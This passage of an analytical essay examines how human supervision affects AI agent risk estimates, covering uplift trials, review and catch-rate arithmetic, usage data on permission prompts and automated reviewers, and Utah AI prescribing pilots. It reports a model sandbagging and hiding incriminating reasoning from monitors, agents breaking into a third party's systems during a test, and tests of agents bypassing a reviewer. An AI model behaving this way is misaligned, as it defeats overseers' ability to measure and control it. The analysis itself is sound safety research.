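Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed it all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Anthropic does not claim that the approach caused the difference.

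The trial shows that people learned less of something new. It doesn't show that experts lose what they already know, so it supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation more than her worry about fading skills. The quiz came right after the task, and Anthropic notes that the results may not predict longer-term skill. The participants worked with an assistant in a sidebar. The trial didn't test an agent that does the whole job, which might leave people with even less practice.

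An engineer who loses debugging skill will probably stop fewer of an agent's harmful actions, including severe ones, so the loss could also affect the chance of a catastrophe. A sceptic could object that tests for dangerous capabilities aren't meant to measure whether engineers are learning Trio, and that omitting a different, milder harm doesn't make an estimate of that chance too low. People have also given up many skills to machines without much regret. If skill loss had no effect on supervision, this objection would be fair as long as nobody treated the estimate as a measure of all the harm an agent can do.

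### How far uplift studies answer the argument

Developers can reply that they already include people when they test for misuse. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The usual method is a randomized trial in which one group gets the AI and a control group doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues themselves praise tests of dangerous capabilities for being essentially tests of a human and an AI together.

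According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use "uplift" mainly for gains that could create or increase a risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain. The paper avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

Uplift trials are a good answer to the worry that people supply what an agent lacks, since participants can contribute their own knowledge and judgment. Their control groups also provide the comparison that the espionage case lacks. But their coverage is limited. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies. Seven examined worst-case misuse in some way, and six were about biology, the most common subject. The median study had 110 participants.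 Most researchers recruited whoever they could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach, which is unlikely to bring in a team of professional spies.

The results also go out of date. One of the experts told Paskov and colleagues that a study measures how well people use AI now, while the safety question is often how well they would do after a few more years of practice. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. That reasoning is weaker if users are getting better at working with models, since uplift could then grow even if the model stayed the same.

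Uplift trials provide little evidence about whether people supervise agents less carefully over time. Participants are trying to complete a task rather than stop an agent from doing something wrong, so the trials don't measure whether people read the actions they approve. A short trial also can't show how a year of permission prompts affects someone's attention.

Trials with people can detect harms to the users themselves if they also test those users without AI. Anthropic's coding trial detected the shortfall in learning only because it tested people without AI afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar check for software work, testing people unaided before and after they use the AI. Misuse studies usually have little reason to add such tests, because loss of skill among attackers is rarely a concern.

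## The view that testing the agent alone gives a safe upper limit

Someone who accepts that supervision changes what agents do can still defend autonomous evaluations as a worst case. Evaluators switch off the safeguards, run the agent without people, and measure how much harm it can do. On this view, supervision can only reduce that harm, so a developer who has prepared for the unsupervised agent has also prepared for the supervised one. The estimate may be too high, but engineers deliberately make the same kind of error when they design a bridge for a heavier load than it will ever carry.

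### Why evaluators keep testing agents alone

An autonomous evaluation is expensive to build but cheap to repeat. In his note on time horizons for METR, Kwa calls both building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", but METR can reuse the tasks and the human times for each new model without recruiting anyone. Measuring how much an agent speeds up real research would be harder. Kwa writes that researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, which would take something like screen recordings. Developers also release models often, which OpenAI gives in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as its reason for using automated tests that it can run on every important model.

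Leaving people out also makes models easier to compare. If two models attempt the same tasks with equally good scaffolds, a difference in their scores probably comes from the models. When people work with the agents, the difference may come from the people instead, since a skilled engineer may get more out of a weak agent than a novice gets out of a strong one.

Safeguards are sometimes missing when they are needed. In 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into a third party's systems, in what the company calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented this, which implies that the agents in the test were not working under them. A risk estimate that assumed those safeguards were in place would have missed the danger during the test, when the harm happened.

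Finally, people may supervise agents less in future, and some agents already work largely alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to covering in its public risk reports any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A test without people is realistic for an agent like that.

### What the developers' frameworks measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each work under a safety framework that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous and how the company will respond to them. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company called it the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI has since announced a revision to cover training and deployment together and better reflect the environments in which models operate, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*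 (2026). Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

Some of their thresholds concern uplift, and others concern what a model can do by itself:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or completes the whole production cycle without a person | Gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources | Helps people with basic technical training, or replaces a rare specialist on a well-funded team |
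| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Gives uplift in high-impact attacks | No separate threshold |
| AI research | High: equals a good engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research, or makes progress five times as fast | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or can automate any team that improves AI | Could replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |

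For biological and chemical weapons, all three companies are mainly concerned with how much a model helps people. They measure this against the past. OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI, so a model's help still counts even if last year's model already offered it. For AI research, the higher thresholds are about replacing people or how fast the whole field moves. The companies differ most on cyberattacks. An agent that made skilled attackers much faster but couldn't finish an attack alone might reach Google's threshold while staying below OpenAI's Critical one.

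A company can define a threshold by uplift and still check it without involving users. OpenAI divides its tests into automated "scalable evaluations", which measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and "deep dives", which can include experts trying to misuse the model or studies in a working laboratory. Its biological weapons tests cover sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Evaluators can grade the model's answers without anyone trying to follow them. If a model stays below the warning levels on the automated tests, a panel of OpenAI's leaders may conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold and recommend no further action.

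Google does use people in its tests for manipulation, where the threshold concerns changes in what people believe and do. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind representative as saying that the company's new evaluations included studies with human participants. To judge whether AI is accelerating AI research, Google can also look at its own progress, which shows what staff and models achieve together, but this comparison has no control group.

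The phrase "without a person" is hard to define exactly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without human intervention". The announcement also uses theוords "without a person guiding each step", which is an easier condition to meet. In the espionage campaign described earlier, people certainly intervened, though nobody guided each step. OpenAI quotes the full threshold in the same announcement, and the looser wording is probably just a plain summary. But the two conditions differ by a handful of human decisions, and those might be all the human help a harmful project needs.

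### Where developers rely on the limit

Google distinguishes a model's inherent risk, before any mitigations, from its residual risk, after them. If the inherent risk assessment shows that a model has reached none of the thresholds, Google considers the risk acceptable. The upper-limit argument justifies stopping there, because a model that is safe without safeguards should be at least as safe with them. Anthropic requires its risk reports to analyse residual risk for every threat they cover.

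Developers use similar reasoning about misaligned models, which act on goals their developers didn't intend. OpenAI suggests "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to show that such a model is safe, because a model that can't carry out tasks by itself can't cause severe harm by itself. Anthropic expects that an early argument against the risk of sabotage may rest heavily on what its models can't do. Neither argument allows for an engineer who unknowingly helps the model past the step where it would have failed alone.

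These arguments also require a test that brings out everything the model can do. Trying to do this is called elicitation, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it in seven developers' policies. OpenAI, which at least on paper tries hardest to approximate the worst case, tests with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds it has. It still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better scaffolds may later get more out of the same model.

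A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This makes a low score from a similar model less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its own capability tests, where it scored high enough to reach the Critical threshold.

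### The arithmetic of the limit

Suppose the test does measure the agent correctly. The case for an upper limit then comes down to one formula:

$$\text{expected harmful events} = n \times p \times (1 - r \times c)$$

Here *n* is the number of actions the agent takes, *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *r* is the review rate and *c* is the catch rate. The formula is similar to the earlier one for the harm rate, except that it gives a count of events and doesn't include undoing the damage.

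As an illustration, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and *p* is 0.001.

- With no review, we should expect ten harmful events.
- If people review every action and catch 95% of the harmful ones, we should expect 0.5.
- If they review every action but catch only 20%, we should expect eight.

As with the earlier formula, review can only lower the total, so the total can't exceed *n* × *p*, or ten events. An autonomous evaluation measures *p* without review, when the total equals this limit. The arithmetic is correct, but the limit is twenty times the total in the second case and only a quarter above it in the third. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that a person reviews everything the agent does.

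For the most severe harms, the important quantity is the chance of at least one event. If the actions are independent of each other, an expected 0.5 events still means a 39% chance of at least one. Even excellent review may therefore leave too much risk of catastrophe.

The evaluator also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of trials. If the true value is 0.001, a test of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no harmful action. An evaluator who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values above about 0.003, and a rate of 0.003 would mean an average of 30 harmful actions in every 10,000. A safe upper limit would have to use 0.003, not the observed rate of zero.

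Running one task a thousand times wouldn't help much either, because the harm may come from a kind of task the evaluator never tried. Kwa makes a similar point about reliability, estimating that measuring the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and that even a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

### How people can push harm past the limit

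The formula uses the same *n* and *p* whether or not anyone supervises the agent. In practice, both may change because people give a supervised agent different work.

The engineer with the customer database might let an unsupervised agent work only on a copy. If she plans to watch it, she might give it the live database, where a mistaken deletion does real damage, which raises *p*. She might also give it a bigger job, since she can step in if it goes wrong, which raises *n*. If both double, there are 20,000 actions with a 0.002 chance of harm each, or 40 harmful events before review. If she catches 95% of them, two get through, well below the supposed limit of ten, but if she catches 20%, 32 get through.

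More generally, *n* × *p* can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *rc*) before the supervised agent does more harm than the limit allows. With full review, that factor is 20 at a catch rate of 95% but only 1.25 at a catch rate of 20%. The limit therefore leaves little room for wider access or harder jobs unless review works well.

Defenders of this view can fairly reply that evaluators should test the agent with the widest access and hardest jobs anyone would give it at work. But such tests would be much harder to build, because the sandbox would have to closely resemble a live company and the evaluator would have to guess which jobs people will give the agent next year.

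Some misconduct, such as trying to bypass a reviewer, is possible only when there is one. OpenAI tested for this by starting agents just after an automated reviewer had refused one of their commands. An agent failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak configuration to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, but a test without a reviewer couldn't have shown this.

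The formula also treats each harmful action as complete in itself, like deleting a table. But many severe harms would take a project in which every step has to succeed. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a project has ten steps and the agent has a 0.9 chance of success at each, independently of the others. Working alone, it finishes 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If a person rescues half of the failed steps, the chance of success rises to 0.95 for each step and 60% for the project. Unlike the accomplice in the earlier ten-step example, she doesn't need any expertise the agent lacks. She also doesn't have to work hard, since on average she faces fewer than one failed step per project.

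The effect of her help depends heavily on the length of the project and also on how good the agent already is. With fifty steps, the agent succeeds about 0.5% of the time alone and 7.7% with the same help, or 15 times as often. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes the ten-step project 90% of the time alone and 95% with help, so leaving her out of the test would cause only a small error. The error is largest for a fairly reliable agent on a long project.

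A user can help an agent by giving it a sentence of missing context. When Epoch AI looked in 2025 at why people still wrote their own emails, it found that an AI often didn't know the person's schedule, what two people had discussed earlier, or whether the person wanted the job on offer. Epoch AI also extrapolated METR's curve and found that a model with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%. A user who can repair failures doesn't need 99% reliability, so she can give the agent much longer tasks than she could if it worked alone.

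Google sets alert thresholds that should give it a warning before a model reaches a critical level. This margin is meant to cover improvements in the model between assessments. Whether it would also cover human help depends on the project's length, since the same help multiplies the chance of success by 1.7 over ten steps and by 15 over fifty.

### When the limit holds

An autonomous evaluation gives a safe upper limit on the risk of accidents and misbehaviour by the agent if several conditions hold. The evaluators must have brought out the agent's full ability and tried enough varied tasks to put a ceiling on *p*. In use, the agent must have no wider access and no more ambitious tasks than in the test, or review must be good enough to make up for the difference. The people around it must only check its work, not help it past steps where it would have failed. And the agent must be no more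 likely to do harm in use than in the test.

An agent that converts data files in a sealed folder, with a person who only accepts or rejects the output, could plausibly meet all of these conditions, but a research agent whose colleagues answer its questions and fix its broken runs would not. For deliberate misuse, testing the agent alone almost by definition doesn't give an upper limit, because the supervisor wants the project to succeed. Developers therefore have good reason to define their weapons thresholds by uplift, and it is worrying when they check those thresholds only with automated tests.

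Researchers need measurements to tell whether the conditions hold. They have to get the review rate from records of use, and even developers can have gaps in their monitoring. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in August 2026 that its monitoring had not covered all of its training and other runs that used tools. To measure the catch rate, researchers have to test reviewers on actions they already know to be harmful. To measure the effect of human help, they have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without a person.

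The remaining unknown is whether *p* is the same in use as in tests. OpenAI came closer to working conditions with a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison doesn't give the rate of harm for either model. The number of flags also depends on what the monitor can see. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so part of the drop in flags could come from misconduct that was harder to spot.

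## How often people supervise agents in practice

Supervision can only make an agent safer if somebody looks at what it does. The review rate, the share of actions that people check, is hard to find in published records. Companies report similar figures, but some count actions and others count turns, sessions or users. Some of the best figures are also out of date, because Anthropic changed the default setting they depended on in August 2026.

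### How long an agent works before it stops

The most detailed records are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the API's tool calls into sessions, so it analysed them one at a time.

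For Claude Code the main unit is the turn, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users was doubling and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

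The median mostly reflects routine exchanges. For example, an engineer asks where the application uses a certain database column, and the agent searches the code and answers within a minute. Long turns are rare, but they make up a larger share of the agent's time than of its turns. If 999 turns lasted 45 seconds each and one lasted 45 minutes, the long one would account for about 6% of the total time. Turn length is only a rough guide to supervision, since a user might watch closely for the full 45 minutes without needing to step in.

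Anthropic compares these turn lengths with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. Even the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes at the time of writing, is about a seventh as long, but the two figures measure different things. METR counts the time a skilled person would need for the task, while Anthropic counts the time the agent spends working, so an agent that took 42 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours would fit both figures. METR's figure also depends on success, whereas a 45-minute turn can end in failure. METR's agent can't ask questions, but an agent in Claude Code can, and a question ends the turn even if the agent gets its answer and then works for another hour.

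Anthropic acknowledges the difference in units and says in a footnote that it is not trying to reason across the two measures. In the main text, however, it concludes that they "together" suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The study has better evidence for this in the length of the longest turns, which grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Users' growing trust therefore probably explains part of the change. A result from Anthropic's own staff is less convincing. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but better models could produce that pattern even if the staff had always given them as much freedom as they could handle.

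### From approving actions to interrupting them

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

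Anthropic thinks that experienced users have shifted to letting the agent run, watching it, and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But the people who reach 750 sessions may always have been more trusting than those who gave up after ten. They may also bring harder jobs, as Anthropic points out, and harder jobs need more input. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Many of these interruptions make the agent more capable by helping with the work, and only some restrain it.

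Claude Code often stops on its own to ask the user for input. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Such stops let users make decisions without having to watch for the right moment to step in. They can't help much when the agent is confidently wrong, because then it has no reason to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

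The API sample covers a wider range of products. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

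The 73% estimate covers many kinds of human involvement. Claude classified each tool call in its context. When Anthropic checked the results by hand, Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but some calls it labeled as having human involvement had none. For example, a transcript might contain a user's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. However, customers' staff may also review the agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see. The 73% is probably too high as an estimate of how often people steer the agent as it works, but it could be too low if checks at any stage count.

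Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Such actions surely cluster, so that many jobs have none and a customer service agent may have dozens. If each action instead had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Most irreversible actions are harmless, since most emails to customers are fine. The 0.8% figure gives a rough limit on how often an agent does something that nobody can take back, and it supports the view that people could undo most of what agents were doing in early 2026.

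### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. That may well be right, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts, and a user who never read any would approve 100%. The contrast with plans is better evidence, because it shows that people using the same product do sometimes push back. But plans also give them more to object to, since even a safe plan may not be what the user wanted, whereas there is rarely a reason to refuse a command to list the files in a folder. To test directly whether people read the prompts, Anthropic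 has also planted dangerous commands among them.

Many actions never trigger a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python", for example, permits nearly any action, because the agent can write a Python program to carry it out. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

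In the February study, 20 to 40% of sessions ran on auto-approve. Comparing this with the later figure, that a quarter of sessions begin in bypass mode, doesn't show a trend, because the later figure measures how sessions start and includes users of every level of experience. The February figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by how many sessions they had completed.

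### The automated reviewer takes over

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer checks tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

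The earlier figures on auto-approve predate this change. They describe people who had to switch the prompts off themselves. A new subscriber who keeps the default settings now sees hardly any prompts, so the share of actions that a person checks one by one is probably close to zero in such sessions.

Auto mode sets aside the broadest of the users' own rules, such as one allowing every Python command, so an automated reviewer now checks commands that previously nobody checked. The total number of actions checked therefore doesn't necessarily fall, though users who used to read every prompt carefully lose that check. The switch was automatic only for people who had never chosen a default. Those who had set a different one, including bypass mode, kept it unless they agreed to change. The people most likely to be switched without making a choice were therefore those still getting prompts. Whether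 they are safer now depends on whether the automated reviewer catches more than they did. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, has moved in the same direction. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an undated post by Gomes and McPeak, describes an automated reviewer that is now the default for new users. Lists of permitted commands and sandboxing handle most actions, so the reviewer checks only a small share. It blocks around 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation, which often leads it to try something safer. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode.

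This leaves the user few decisions. Suppose a chat has 100 actions and the reviewer checks ten of them (the ten is invented). The reviewer blocks 0.4 actions per chat on average, and only some of those blocks reach the user, so she decides on well under one action in a hundred. Gomes and McPeak consider this a success because people who get too many prompts stop reading them. That may be right, but a Cursor user in 2026 may be supervising mainly by reading the finished code.

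### A company where agents outwork the staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic's employees were directing worked six hours for every hour that an employee worked. An employee who did nothing but watch them would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. The ratio leaves out the agents with the least supervision. It counts only agents that employees direct themselves and excludes fleets that run entirely on their own, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

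Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, estimates that marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours a week, legal and policy staff 26, finance staff 43, and engineering and research staff 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

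An engineer who read for 40 hours a week and did nothing else would get through about 9% of the agents' output. Much of the other 91% is intermediate work, and a good set of tests can make reading it unnecessary. But nobody at Anthropic can be supervising agents by reading everything they write, so a risk estimate that assumes full human review would be wrong there.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This could mean that people supervise closely, since the work stops without them, or equally that they have a long queue of requests and answer each one as fast as they can. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes complains that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency. If so, he has to work out for himself which requests deserve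 a careful look.

The share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, mistakenly gives the second figure as 22% of employees' time. The two shares would match only if these sessions lasted as long as others and employees did all their work in sessions.

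Anthropic's staff aren't typical users, since they build the agents they use and have auto mode on by default. Yet in an earlier survey by Anthropic, most of them reported that they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. The survey collected opinions and the later study measured hours, so the results can't be compared directly, but the staff were evidently supervising quite actively at the time of the survey. Other companies may also supervise less as agents improve, or they may keep much more supervision if mistakes would do them more harm.

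### Surveys of users and builders

Outside Anthropic, people describe much closer supervision. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers in 177 countries. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% said their agents couldn't make system changes without approval.

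This seems hard to reconcile with a product in which a quarter of sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Part of the explanation is that each respondent counts once, while a heavy user can contribute hundreds of sessions. In an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Respondents could also have meant different things by "intervention". A developer who switches off the prompts all afternoon and then reads the final code change could truthfully say that she never lets the agent finish alone. Some respondents probably described the supervision their employer requires, which may be more than they do.

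For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, in fields from banking to healthcare. The survey yielded data on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Respondents reported how many steps 60 of these systems ran before a person had to step in. 68% ran for at most ten steps, and 47% for fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for considerably longer.

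Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks beforehand, so the agent had little room to choose its own course. At one company, the agent suggests how to deal with a fault in a live system and an engineer carries out the suggestion. At others, a model scores its confidence in each answer, and an expert reviews the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. If the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors, the expert can see most of the bad answers even with a low review rate.

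Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of deployed systems relied on people to check whether outputs were correct. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and the checking could take place during development as well as in use. Each system counts once, whether it serves a few dozen people a day or a million. The study ran from April to November 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. I would be wary of applying them to late 2026 because the coding tools changed so quickly.

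### Why people can be involved and still approve nearly everything

The main figures have different denominators, and each leaves something open:

| Figure | Share of what | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 73% have a human involved | Tool calls on Anthropic's API | Whether the person checked that action |
| 9% end in an interruption | Turns by experienced Claude Code users | How many turns needed one |
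| 97% get approval | Permission prompts in Claude Code | How many actions never produced a prompt |
| 25% start with prompts bypassed | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Whether the user watched or read the result |
| 7% interrupt the user | Cursor chats with the automated reviewer on | How many actions each chat contained |
| 63% rarely or never let agents finish alone | People in Stack Overflow's survey | What they counted as intervention |
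| 68% run for at most ten steps | Deployed systems in the 2025 survey | How carefully the person checks those steps |

A hypothetical week shows how such figures fit together. An engineer runs four sessions, and her agent takes 100 actions in each. She bypasses the approval prompts in one session. In each of the other three, rules she has set allow 60 actions automatically, so she gets prompts for the remaining 40, or 120 in all. She approves 97% of them and refuses about four.

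She sets the tasks and reads the results, so she would truthfully say in a survey that she is involved in every session. She also approves nearly every action she is asked about. But the review rate is only 30% (120 prompts for 400 actions), and she stops 1% of the actions the agent attempts. If harmful actions were as likely to produce a prompt as harmless ones, even a perfect reviewer in her position would stop only 30% of the harmful ones.

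The phrase "a human is in the loop" is too vague to justify lowering a risk estimate by any particular amount. The size of the reduction depends on which of the agent's actions people see, which can't be determined from a figure for sessions or users.

### What the companies' own data can show

Most of the detailed figures come from companies that sell agents, and each company can see only its own products. Almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works, so people might supervise a legal or medical agent quite differently. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to agents that take many steps. Several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests rather than real work, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades its models ordered took place.

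The companies also have an interest in the results. Anthropic published the 97% approval rate in an article that explains why users should accept automated review, and Cursor published its figures with the launch of a similar feature. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's staff study, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing, when a company has reason to say its product does most of the work.

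The numbers may still be accurate, but some deserve more trust than others. A count of how often users clicked "approve" leaves little room for interpretation, whereas the vendor's own model judged whether a human was "involved" in a tool call. Even with simple counts, the company chooses which to publish. Anthropic's August article gives the share of prompts that users approve, but not the share of actions that produce a prompt, which is needed to calculate a review rate.

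### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has a more open approach, in which a published plan sets the amount of human review. A pilot there lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system can choose only preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards on a daily basis. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

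Physicians may do as much reviewing in the second stage as in the first, but they now review prescriptions after they are issued, when the patient may have already started the treatment. In terms of the earlier formula for the harm rate, physicians now undo harmful actions instead of stopping them. According to Nolla Health, clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If that holds and each patient gets one prescription, physicians would object to fewer than 20 of the 500 prescriptions. That is probably tolerable for acne cream, and many of the objections may be differences of taste.

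In Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The random sample helps estimate how often the system errs. If 1% of renewals were wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one error. But sampling protects few individual patients, because about nine out of ten bad renewals would never reach a physician.

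In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state agencies' reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah DOPL and OAIP, 2026). The board objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand. It also warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. A reviewer who checks only whether each renewal matches the last prescription could miss that harm.

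In a third pilot, with Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce relaxes physician review only if physicians agree with the AI often enough. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine. Monthly random samples follow. This rule is stricter than any in the coding tools, where users can loosen supervision whenever they like, but it works only if physicians check the requests carefully. If they approved requests as readily as Claude Code's users approve prompts, agreement would be high and the state would relax the review even though the requests had not been properly checked.

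## Whether supervision catches dangerous actions and errors

A risk estimate needs both the number of actions people see and the catch rate, which researchers measure by planting bad actions and counting how many of them reviewers stop. In experiments from 2026, people stopped between about one in seven and three in four. The experiments differed in how rare and how obvious the bad actions were, and in what information came with them.

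### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic reported the largest experiment in its August 2026 article announcing automated review as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

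The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points.

Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

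| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

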